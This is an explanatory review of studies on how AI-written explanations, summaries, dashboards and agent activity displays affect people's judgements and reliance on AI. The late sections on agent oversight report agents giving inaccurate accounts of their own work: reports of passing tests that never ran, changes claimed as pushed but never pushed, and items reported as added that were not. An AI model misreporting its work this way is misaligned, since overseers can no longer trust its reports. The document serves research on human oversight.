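Developers can train a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions, instead of choosing the wording by hand. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using a task in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations were lists of hints, each beginning with "Look for", and did not state a verdict.

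The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by existing commercial models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers then trained a small program, the simulator, to predict a reader's decision from a post and its hints. It predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 60.8% when it had only the post.

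Next, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a high score. For each post, the model wrote eight sets of hints, and the simulator estimated the chance q that a reader would decide correctly after seeing each one. The reward was:

reward = 1 + log(q), but never less than −5

Hints with a 90% chance of leading to a correct decision score 0.89, hints with a 50% chance score 0.31, and hints with a 10% chance score -1.30. Misleading hints therefore lower the score more than good hints raise it. The researchers also subtracted small penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.

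They compared this method with three others. One replaced the human decisions with those of a language model acting as a reader. Another rewarded the hint-writing model for reaching the right verdict itself, and the third trained it on hints that an AI judge preferred. In the final experiment, 693 people made 7,455 decisions about new posts, and each person saw hints from only one method. The percentages below are the researchers' estimates, adjusted for differences between people and posts. The d′ values, calculated here from those estimates, measure how well people told human posts from AI posts.

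| What the training rewarded | Correct decisions, all posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% | 0.70 |
| Correct decisions by a simulated reader | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% | 0.26 |
| The model's own right verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% | 0.23 |
| Approval by an AI judge | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% | 0.05 |

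Training on human decisions clearly produced the most useful hints of the four. The AI judge's preferences were a poor substitute, partly because it favoured hints about informal, human-sounding language even when an AI had written the post. A language model was also a poor stand-in for a reader, since it judged 76.4% of posts correctly with the same hints that left people's accuracy close to chance.

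It is less clear that the trained hints improved people's own judgement. In the published examples, the hints for human-written posts include "grammatical awkwardness", while those for AI-written posts include "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". A reader could infer the model's verdict from such phrases and accept it without examining the post. She would then do well when the model was right and badly when it was wrong, as happens with ordinary reliance on AI advice.

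To find out, researchers would need one group that saw only the model's verdict and another that saw no hints, and this experiment had neither. The verdict alone might even have worked better. The model rewarded for its own accuracy was right on 85.7% of test posts, so people who always followed its verdicts would have beaten all four groups.

The groups also ranged from 119 to 230 people. Random assignment with equal odds for each group would almost never produce sizes this uneven. Either the odds were unequal or some groups lost more people than others, and uneven losses could bias the comparison.

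The method also needs thousands of decisions with known right answers. A company that screens job applicants rarely has them.

### One recommendation worded three ways

The table shows three wordings of the recommendation to reject the warehouse supervisor. The predictions are tentative because the experiments mostly changed one or two features at a time. Biswas and Lin point out that people in real conversations encounter many such cues at once.

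| Wording | What the evidence predicts |
|---|---|
| "I am sure you should reject this applicant. The post clearly requires three years of planning experience, and he has only two. He also has an unexplained gap in 2023, and without doubt other candidates have a stronger background in logistics." | The manager is most confident in this version, whether or not the recommendation is right. She is less likely to notice that the comparison with other candidates has no support. |
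| "I am not sure, but you should perhaps reject this applicant. He may not have enough planning experience." | She is less confident and probably accepts less often. This helps only if the system uses such wording mainly when it is likely to be wrong. |
| "Reject. The post requires three years of planning experience, and the CV lists two. The CV does not say what he did in 2023." | She is probably less confident than with the first version. She can check both figures, and she knows which missing fact could change the decision. |

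The last version expresses doubt about a particular fact instead of the whole answer. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how to help people deal with uncertainty in long AI responses, lists cues about what may be unreliable as one form of expressed uncertainty. None of the experiments above compared a specific doubt with a general one. The argument for a specific doubt is that the manager can act on it. She can ask the applicant what he did in 2023, but she can't tell what to check from "I am not sure".

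## Summarising other people's material: framing, order and omission

A summary can shift a reader's judgement even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the three referees in the warehouse supervisor's application all call him reliable, and one adds that he once missed the deadline for a stock count. An AI system could summarise their letters as "Referees describe him as reliable" or as "One referee reports a missed deadline". Both are accurate, but a manager who reads only the second will probably think less of him.

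How far a summary shifts a reader's view depends on which points it includes, which side it stresses, where it appears on the page and whether the reader opens the letters it summarises. When there is no known correct answer, researchers measure how far people's ratings move, and then have to work out whether the change was justified.

### What a summary leaves out

Small omissions can change the meaning of a source. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one-sided summaries of mock search results on health topics. According to one result, artificial sweeteners might help people manage their weight in the short term; according to another, they do not help in the long term. The summary of benefits states that sweeteners "can aid in managing weight", without limiting this to the short term. The summary of harms from fluoride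 in drinking water lists four risks, three of which come from high or excessive doses. It leaves out a result explaining that communities adjust the fluoride level to public health guidelines.

The researchers had asked for one-sided text, but ordinary summaries also lose qualifications. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports a comparison by Peters and Chin-Yee in which chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralise a scientific finding. Telling the chatbots to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralised conclusions nearly twice as likely. Models can also slant summaries without being asked to. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025) examined AI summaries of 20,344 news articles on five disputed issues in US politics and found that several models consistently leaned towards the Democrats. The models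 in both studies are now old, so the rates may have changed.

Some summaries omit whole sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared summaries of the top five results for ten social science queries with the titles, abstracts and keywords of those results. They rated five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries fully correct and recorded missing results twice among the errors in the others. Only two of Llama 4 Scout's summaries were fully correct. They left out no results, but some cited a wrong or invented study number. Ten queries are too few to rank the models. However, a missing result is harder for a reader to catch than a wrong study number, because she has to compare the summary with the list of results rather than just look up a citation.

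### Opposite summaries of the same search results

Xu and colleagues tested whether one-sided summaries change people's views when the full results are on the same page. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In April 2025, 2,004 US adults each looked at a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve short results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, placed at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered either the benefits or the harms.

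Afterwards, participants used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy. In the table, d is the difference in ratings from the group without a summary, divided by the typical spread of ratings. It is unrelated to d′. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | No summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms | d, benefits | d, harms |
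|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 3.43 | 3.81 | 3.05 | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use | 3.45 | 3.59 | 3.10 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Policy | 2.18 | 2.25 | 1.84 | 0.04 | −0.23 |

Attitudes in the two summary groups moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, and the gap between them was 0.76 points, or about half the typical spread. People spent an average of about a minute and a half on the page. They gave their ratings straight away, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts.

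Xu and colleagues report that AI summaries changed all three outcomes, but for intentions and policy, only the summaries of harms had a statistically significant effect on their own. The researchers had preregistered a plan to compare each group separately, but later adopted an overall test that combined both kinds of summary. A clear effect of one kind was enough to pass that test. The effects of the two kinds did not differ significantly, so the table is not good evidence that summaries of harms persuade more than summaries of benefits.

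The direction of the policy scores is also unclear. The paper describes the question as measuring support for restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, with higher scores meaning more support. By that description, people who learned about harms became less supportive of restrictions. But the researchers treat the lower score as a move towards the summary's position, which makes sense only if they reversed the scale.

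Summaries of benefits changed attitudes and intentions more among people who knew little about the topic. The effect of summaries of harms depended much less on familiarity. People who trusted AI more also responded more strongly, although not on every outcome. Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced those ratings.

The summaries were meant to contain only information already in the results. They mention a few details missing from the published list, such as *Listeria* in raw milk, but that list shortens at least some of the text that participants saw. If the summaries added little or nothing, their effect came mainly from repeating and highlighting one side. Some of the health claims were false, but every group's page included them, and the researchers corrected them afterwards.

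### Before the sources or after them

The summaries influenced attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. The gap in attitudes between people who read about benefits and people who read about harms was 0.97 points for summaries at the top and 0.57 for those in the middle. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in attitudes to anchoring on what comes first. Slightly more people said they had read the summary when it was at the top (78%, compared with 73% for the middle), but that difference is too small to explain much.

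Xu and colleagues measured views only once, whereas Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured them three times so they could see what each source changed. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the product's Amazon page without any customer opinions. They then saw either an AI summary of reviews or four actual reviews, and finally the other. At each stage, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

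Each participant saw either the summary first or the reviews first for all four products, and saw every combination of positive or negative summary with positive or negative reviews. The table shows how far people's attitudes moved, on average, towards the summary's position. These figures are calculated here from the researchers' statistical model, for someone with an average earlier rating.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
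|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A negative summary shown first moved ratings by about a point and a half on a five-point scale, far more than in any other case. Positive summaries may have moved ratings less partly because people had already read the seller's description, and a rating that starts at 4 can rise by only one point.

Reviews, by contrast, moved ratings by about the same amount in either position. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, the reviews moved ratings roughly twice as far as the summary. The researchers had predicted that the summary would have the larger effect.

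Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors people's judgement and that only reviews can displace the anchor. Their analysis supports this only in part, because it shows that ratings moved further towards the sources overall when the summary came first but does not compare people's final ratings. If people had anchored strongly on the summary, reviews read after it should have moved them less than reviews read first, and that did not happen. People also have a sensible reason to ignore a summary that comes second, since they have just read the four reviews it condenses and will expect little new from it.

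The way the researchers made the summaries limits what the experiment can show about framing. They took Amazon's real summaries and reversed the judgements by hand, so that a camera with a "fast" autofocus became one with a "slow" autofocus. This kept the length and topics the same, but the reversed summaries contradicted what customers wrote instead of selecting from it, as a slanted summary does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real summaries are also more measured.

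Unaltered summaries can also affect buying decisions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a project in which 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The researchers also found that chatbots often invented content, so both false statements and framing may have contributed to the difference.

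### When readers don't notice the influence

After each product, Wang and colleagues asked people to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Reviews ranked well ahead, averaging 1.33, while the summary came last at 2.36. The researchers compared these rankings with the changes in each person's ratings. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had moved their rating more. People made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases.

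The researchers take this to mean that people underestimate how much summaries influence them. They may be right, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, and people can find a source helpful without it changing their rating. Suppose a negative summary lowers someone's rating from 4 to 2, and four reviews with detailed complaints then convince her that 2 is correct. She could reasonably call the reviews more helpful than the summary because they gave her grounds for her rating, even though they did not change it. Asking people which source had changed their mind would be a fairer test.

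A company shouldn't rely on users to report that a summary swayed them. General warnings about AI may not help much either, because many participants already said they preferred human opinions, and the summaries changed their ratings anyway.

### Describing both sides or counting them

A summary that describes both sides of a discussion avoids being one-sided, but it can mislead readers about how evenly opinion is divided. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions of political topics. They tested an AI-written text describing the arguments and an AI summary giving the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The text made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. The percentages moved people towards the majority view more than the comments alone did.

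A fair-sounding summary can give a false impression of balance. If 18 commenters support a new bus lane and two oppose it, "Some commenters welcome the plan, while others have concerns" is true but leaves out the proportions. Giving the counts corrects this, but it also shows readers which view is more popular, and that may sway them whether or not the majority has better arguments.

The better format therefore depends on whether the number of people holding a view is relevant evidence. If 18 of 20 customers report that a dog leash snapped, the count is strong evidence about the leash's quality. The same count of strangers who dislike a policy is much weaker evidence about whether the policy is good. The manager's references fall between these two cases. The summary "All three referees call him reliable; one mentions a missed deadline" gives her the proportions and keeps the reservation.

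The discussions in this experiment were artificial, and the commenters held strong, one-sided views. On a live platform, people know some of the commenters and return to the same arguments many times. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in interactive, simulated social media environments. Summaries led people to write better comments but engage less with the discussion itself.

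### Whether readers still open the sources

In the product experiment, reviews could correct a first impression because everyone had to read them, but on a real page a reader can stop after the summary. According to a 2025 Pew Research Center article cited by Wang and colleagues, Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. This is consistent with readers stopping at the summary, but it doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google may show them mainly for questions that need only a short answer.

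Findings on whether AI tools reduce visits to original sources are mixed. Schott and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI chat tools visited fewer original sources, and an eye-tracking experiment by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which Google's summaries attracted attention but didn't change how often people clicked.

In their own user study, thirty social scientists and social science students each did two ten-minute searches for publications or data in an academic search engine, one with an AI summary of the top five results and one without. They opened an average of 3.83 results with the summary and 4.67 without it. The drop occurred only when people searched for a topic they knew well. On assigned topics, they opened slightly more results with the summary. None of these differences was statistically significant.

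Participants also felt slightly more confident about which results to explore when they had the summary (5.43 out of 7, compared with 5.13), but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.41 to 1.01. The study was too small to rule out either a noticeable rise in confidence or a small fall. Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without, and seven had no preference.

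People may have kept reading because they had to build a list of sources, so a summary wasn't enough, and because each result came with a preview of its abstract. But the manager has to make a decision, and she may think a paragraph about the references is all she needs. The study also had no expert ratings of the sources people chose, so it can't show whether summaries led them to better or worse ones.

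### Telling a justified change of mind from a framing effect

A summary may change someone's mind for a good reason. If the manager skimmed the three letters and missed a paragraph about the supervisor's six months on the planning desk, a summary that mentions it should raise her opinion of him, because she would have reached the same view by reading the letters carefully. A change in her opinion is a framing effect if presenting the same letters differently would have led her to a different view.

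An experiment needs the right comparison groups to separate the effect of the letters from the effect of the framing. In this invented example, five groups of managers have the same letters and rate the same applicant from 1 to 10. The columns show the average ratings expected if the managers' judgement followed the letters and if it followed the framing.

| What the group has | Judgement follows the letters | Judgement follows the framing |
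|---|---|---|
| Letters alone, little time | 5 | 5 |
| Letters and a balanced summary | 6 | 5 |
| Letters and a favourable summary | 6 | 6 |
| Letters and an unfavourable summary | 6 | 4 |
| Letters alone, plenty of time | 6 | 5 |

Comparing opposite framings of the same letters shows whether readers' judgement follows the letters or the framing. Ratings will be the same if it follows the letters and 2 points apart if it follows the framing. Comparing the favourable summary with the letters alone can't show this, because ratings rise from 5 to 6 in both columns.

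When opposite framings produce different ratings, researchers can tell which group is mistaken only by comparing each group's ratings with the average rating of people who have had time to read everything. A summary improves hurried readers' judgement if it moves their ratings towards that average, and harms it if it moves them away. The balanced summary lets researchers separate the effect of slant from the effect of having any summary at all. It should reflect the proportions of views in the letters, since Govers and colleagues found that describing both sides can exaggerate how evenly people are divided.

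Xu and colleagues included two of these comparisons, opposite framings and the sources alone. Since everyone had the same twelve results, the 0.76-point gap in attitudes is good evidence of a framing effect. The two framing groups' average ratings were 3.05 and 3.81, so whatever average a careful reading of the results would support, at least one group was 0.38 points or more away from it. Because the experiment had no balanced summary and no group of careful readers, it shows that a slanted summary can shift attitudes, but not how far the summaries in real search engines do so.

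The product experiment is harder to interpret because it had no standard for which source people should have followed. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants mostly sided with the reviews. But they saw only four reviews, while an Amazon summary covers many more, and a summary of several hundred opinions could be the better guide.

A factual quiz cannot replace these comparisons, because people can learn a lot from a slanted text. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how much people remembered about historical events such as a 1919 general strike in Seattle. Readers of ChatGPT's summaries answered more questions correctly than readers of an expert blog post or Wikipedia, even when the summaries had a political slant. This may be partly because, in the first experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to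 cover them. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which AI history summaries subtly shifted people's social and political views, even though the summaries were factually accurate.

Telling the manager to be sceptical of AI won't bring back praise that a summary left out, so the company has to look for slant before she sees the text. It can take a sample of past summaries and have someone mark each point in the sources and in the summary as favourable or unfavourable:

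slant = share of favourable points in the summary − share of favourable points in the sources

If the letters contain 12 favourable points and 8 unfavourable ones, and the summary keeps 4 favourable and 1 unfavourable, the slant is 80% − 60% = +20 percentage points. One summary with so few points is weak evidence, but an average of +20 across a hundred applicants would be a clear sign of a problem. The company should also calculate the average for each group of applicants, because a favourable slant for some and an unfavourable one for others can cancel out. The measure counts every point equally, whether it is a missed deadline or a conviction for fraud, so someone still has to check whether the summaries leave out the most important points.

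## Building dashboards of data, scores and agent activity

Dashboards usually leave out even more than source summaries do. They reduce a year of staff records to a line on a chart, an application to a score, and an hour of an AI agent's work to a green tick.

### Headings and takeaways on charts

Suppose the manager's dashboard has a chart of staff leaving the warehouse. Fourteen left last year. Twelve have left this year, eight of them in the last three months. A language model could head the chart "Departures down 14% on last year" or "Two-thirds of this year's departures came in the last three months". Both headings are true, but the first suggests that the problem is easing and the second that it is getting worse.

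Older research on titles written by people suggests that a dashboard's heading will shape what its reader remembers. In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018) showed people charts on disputed topics under titles that favoured one side. Readers took opposing messages from the same chart, depending on its title, yet tended to regard the chart as neutral. Their attitudes did not change significantly. In a 2019 follow-up, titles that contradicted the data made more readers suspect bias, but what readers recalled still matched the title more often than the chart.

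The experiments measured memory and attitudes, not decisions, so they don't show that an AI-written heading would change how many people the manager hires. To test this, a company could show two groups of managers the same chart, each group with one of the two headings above, and compare the staffing levels they choose.

A takeaway is easier to check than most AI-written text because the data are on the same screen. Software can recalculate "down 14%" and block the heading if the figure is wrong, but it can't decide whether the heading should report the yearly total or the last three months. The company can make that choice in advance. For example, it can require every heading to compare the latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier: "8 departures in the last three months, 4 in the same months last year". This gives the model less room to pick whichever comparison makes the better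 story, but it is an untested precaution.

### One 12% risk shown three ways

Suppose a model also estimates that the warehouse supervisor has a 12% chance of leaving within a year of being hired. The estimate is based on 50 of the company's past hires who were similar, 6 of whom left within a year. The dashboard could show "12%", a red label reading "High risk", or "6 of 50 similar hires left within a year".

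The percentage is compact and lets the manager compare applicants, but it looks more certain than it is. With only 50 past hires, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%, so a second applicant with a risk of 10% may not be a safer choice.

The red label depends on a threshold that someone chose. If red starts at 10%, an applicant with a risk of 12% looks the same as one with a risk of 60%, while applicants at 9% and 11% look different. The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs, as it does when a reader decides whether to accept AI advice. If an early departure costs $9,000 and turning away a good applicant costs $3,000, the threshold should be 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 9,000) = 25%, and the supervisor's 12% is well below it. A threshold of 10% makes sense only if an early departure costs nine times as much as losing a good applicant. The manager can't see any of this from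 the colour. To find out how much the colour influences her, a company would need to test the same label and number with and without the red.

She can see from the count how much evidence there is, whereas "12 in 100" would suggest 100 past cases. But counts can mislead when the totals differ. In *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. A reader may also think "30 of 400" is worse than "6 of 50", although the rates are 7.5% and 12%. Showing both forms, as in "6 of 50 (12%)", helps prevent both mistakes.

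Some dashboards add a confidence figure, which is easy to confuse with the risk. If the model predicts that the supervisor will stay, "88% confident" only restates the 12% risk, but the manager might think that the model is right about 88% of all applicants. As with verbal expressions of certainty, the figure helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Even then, it may not improve decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing an AI's confidence helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The paper suggests that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, so that they can do better when it is unsure.

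A company should check risk scores against past results, just as it should check a model's stated confidence. If the scores are accurate, about 12% of the people it hired with a score of about 12% will have left within a year.

### Explanation dashboards and chat assistants

Many dashboards also explain their scores. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such explanations work better on a dashboard or in a conversation. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

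One group saw only the advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the features that most influenced the prediction and the smallest change to the application that would reverse it. Two more groups could get the same kinds of explanation from a chat assistant. One group's assistant offered a menu of ready-made questions, and the other's used GPT-4 to answer questions people typed.

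| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu-based chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Correct acceptance rate | 76% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| False acceptance rate | 70% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

The two acceptance rates are calculated here from the published accuracy and agreement. They show that the dashboard made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People with the GPT-4 chat accepted nearly all of its wrong advice. In every group, the two rates were close, so people could hardly tell good advice from bad. But the false acceptance rates are based on only three wrong recommendations per person, and a different three might have been easier to spot.

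The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People using the dashboard or the menu-based chat did slightly better because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, as the manager did in the first invented example. A fifth group used a version of the menu-based chat that referred back to the reasons they had given for their first decision. This was meant to make them think harder, but it did not significantly improve their reliance on the AI.

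The dashboard and chats look better in people's ratings than in their decisions. People with the dashboard or either menu-based chat rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than people who saw only the advice. He and colleagues also state that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but those differences were not statistically significant. On a test of understanding that asked which features mattered most, people with the GPT-4 chat did worse than those with the dashboard. They also took longer, averaging 62 minutes for the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the advice-only group. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan, so its results are more exploratory.

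A chat assistant may be more useful for finding facts than for explaining a prediction. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three tasks about a simulated factory. About half used a dashboard of charts and filters, and the others asked questions of a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that drew on the same data. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later tasks required combining more pieces of information. Scores in the table are shares of the maximum possible score.

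| Task | Score, chat | Score, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chat was clearly faster only on the easiest of the three tasks. Averaged over all three, the scores did not differ significantly. The paper contradicts itself on whether the chat's higher score on the easiest task was reliable. The results section gives an interval of 2 to 13 percentage points for the gap, but the discussion reports no significant difference on any single task. The analysis does support the finding that the chat's advantage shrank between the easiest task and the hardest.

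People with the chat also found the work less demanding, especially on the easiest task. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chat saves people from learning where everything is, while a dashboard helps them compare several figures by keeping them all in view. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so results with the dashboard may have caught up because people had practised with it rather than because the later tasks suited it better.

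Although the chat saved effort, managers who used it said they were about as willing to act on information from their tool alone as managers in the other group. People with the chat were more willing to rely on it if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool. These answers are stated intentions, and the experiment was not designed to test whether people would notice a wrong answer from the chat.

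The final analysis left out 100 of the 234 people who entered the main study because they dropped out, failed checks, ignored instructions or had technical problems. If one interface's group lost more struggling users than the other's, the comparison would favour that interface.

There is little evidence that AI-generated dashboards change real decisions. The loan experiment used applications from a public dataset, and the managers spent less than half an hour on an invented factory. Neither study followed people who had to bear the consequences of a bad loan or a stopped machine. A company that replaces its dashboard with a chat assistant can reasonably expect simple questions to take less time, but it shouldn't assume that managers will make better decisions.

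### Errors in an agent's list of steps

When an AI agent finishes a task, the manager has to judge both its result and its actions. Suppose she asks an agent to request references from the supervisor's three referees. The agent's display might list every page it opened and every email it sent, with a short summary after each group of steps.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the display of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The display lists the agent's plan, actions and summaries, and keeps screenshots of the pages it visited.

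In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six people noticed. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway. In another task, the agent reported adding three items to a food order when it had added only two, and the participant believed the report. Participants also found the lists long and repetitive.

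The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written answer linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" listed any assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met. For each display, participants judged three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

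| Display | Judged correctly, wrong answers | Judged correctly, right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Answer with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it made the sequence of steps easy to follow but hid mistakes within a step. For example, an agent can sensibly search for a child's ticket price, open the right website and still use the wrong number. However, each display came with different tasks, so the specification may have done best because its errors were easier to find. Participants also spent the most time on it.

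For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took people to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four tasks with this display and four with the original one. Half the agent's answers were wrong.

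Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the original display to 77.1% with the new one, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the original display and all 24 with the new one. The redesign did not help them catch more wrong answers. With each display, they caught 13 of the 24 and accepted the other 11, a false acceptance rate of 46%.

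It did change how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Judgement | Confidence, original display | Confidence, new display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

People using the original display were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. This useful difference disappeared with the new display. The figures for accepted wrong answers come from 11 judgements per display, so the size of the change is very uncertain. People also caught errors about 40 seconds faster on average with the new display, but there were so few cases that this could be due to chance.

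The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so an unmet requirement still got a green tick if the agent reported meeting it. A real product that took the status from the agent might do the same. A safer design, which the study did not test, would reserve green for requirements confirmed by something other than the agent and mark the rest "reported by the agent" in a neutral colour.

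The list of assumptions is more promising, because a list of actions doesn't draw attention to choices the agent made without asking. For the aquarium, the agent had assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the twelve people in the first study noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Several participants in the later studies said they found listed assumptions helpful, and some used them to find errors. But a list made by the agent can still omit an important assumption.

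### What agents leave out of their closing reports

Someone who doesn't want to read 60 steps will probably read the agent's closing report, the message it writes when it finishes. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions. Their data came from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects.

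On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session, largely because reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Readers don't want a sentence about every file an agent opened, so the low percentage doesn't show that reports leave out anything important. It also doesn't identify troubled sessions, since the share of actions omitted was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work.

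The study's second figure has the same problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a language model to reconstruct each log from the report alone, and it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. They take this to mean that a reader can recover about a fifth of what the agent did. But the score mostly reflects length. If a report correctly described four of 59 actions, and the model listed only those four, it would score 0.13. The test also involved no human readers.

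One report on a coding agent's work stated that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run, only searches through the test files. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log ended with a status check. A developer who relied on these reports might release untested code or assume that colleagues had changes they never received.

It is unclear how common such false claims are. An automatic check classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but it did not work well. A person reviewed 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle and found support for 36, while the software found support for 66. The two agreed only slightly more often than chance. The researchers rightly draw no conclusions from the 35.3%. They suspect the true share is higher because the software was lenient, but the 99 claims were not a random sample, so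 they can't be used to estimate it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports resemble the agent's original plan more than what it did. They sorted every planned step, action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

drift towards the plan = share of the report that appears in order in the plan − share that appears in order in the log

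Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but doesn't run the test. If its report mentions editing and testing, both reported actions are in the plan but only one of the two is in the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

The typical drift across 2,327 sessions was zero, but drift rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). A reader may therefore be most likely to get the planned version of events when the agent has done something else. Part of this link could come from the method, which classified plans and reports by their wording but actions by the tool the agent used. If the agent ran a command to "check the tests" and the wording method classified that phrase as reading, the plan and report would match each other and differ from the log, even if the report was accurate.

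The findings support a few simple additions to a closing report. Software can compare each claim of success with the action that would confirm it, and flag "All tests pass" when no test has run. It can also list planned steps that never happened, and always show actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder, because there are few of them. In these sessions, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, about one for every five sessions.

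### Displays that link claims to evidence

People can check an agent's answer against the few pages it depends on instead of reading the whole log. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 tasks in which agents used websites and judged that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages. It then reopens them as working web pages, with the agent's searches and filters applied and the evidence highlighted in red. An ordinary link might open the website without those searches and filters. In one example, someone asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in Highland Park, a different city. The user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there, while keeping the agent's other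 settings.

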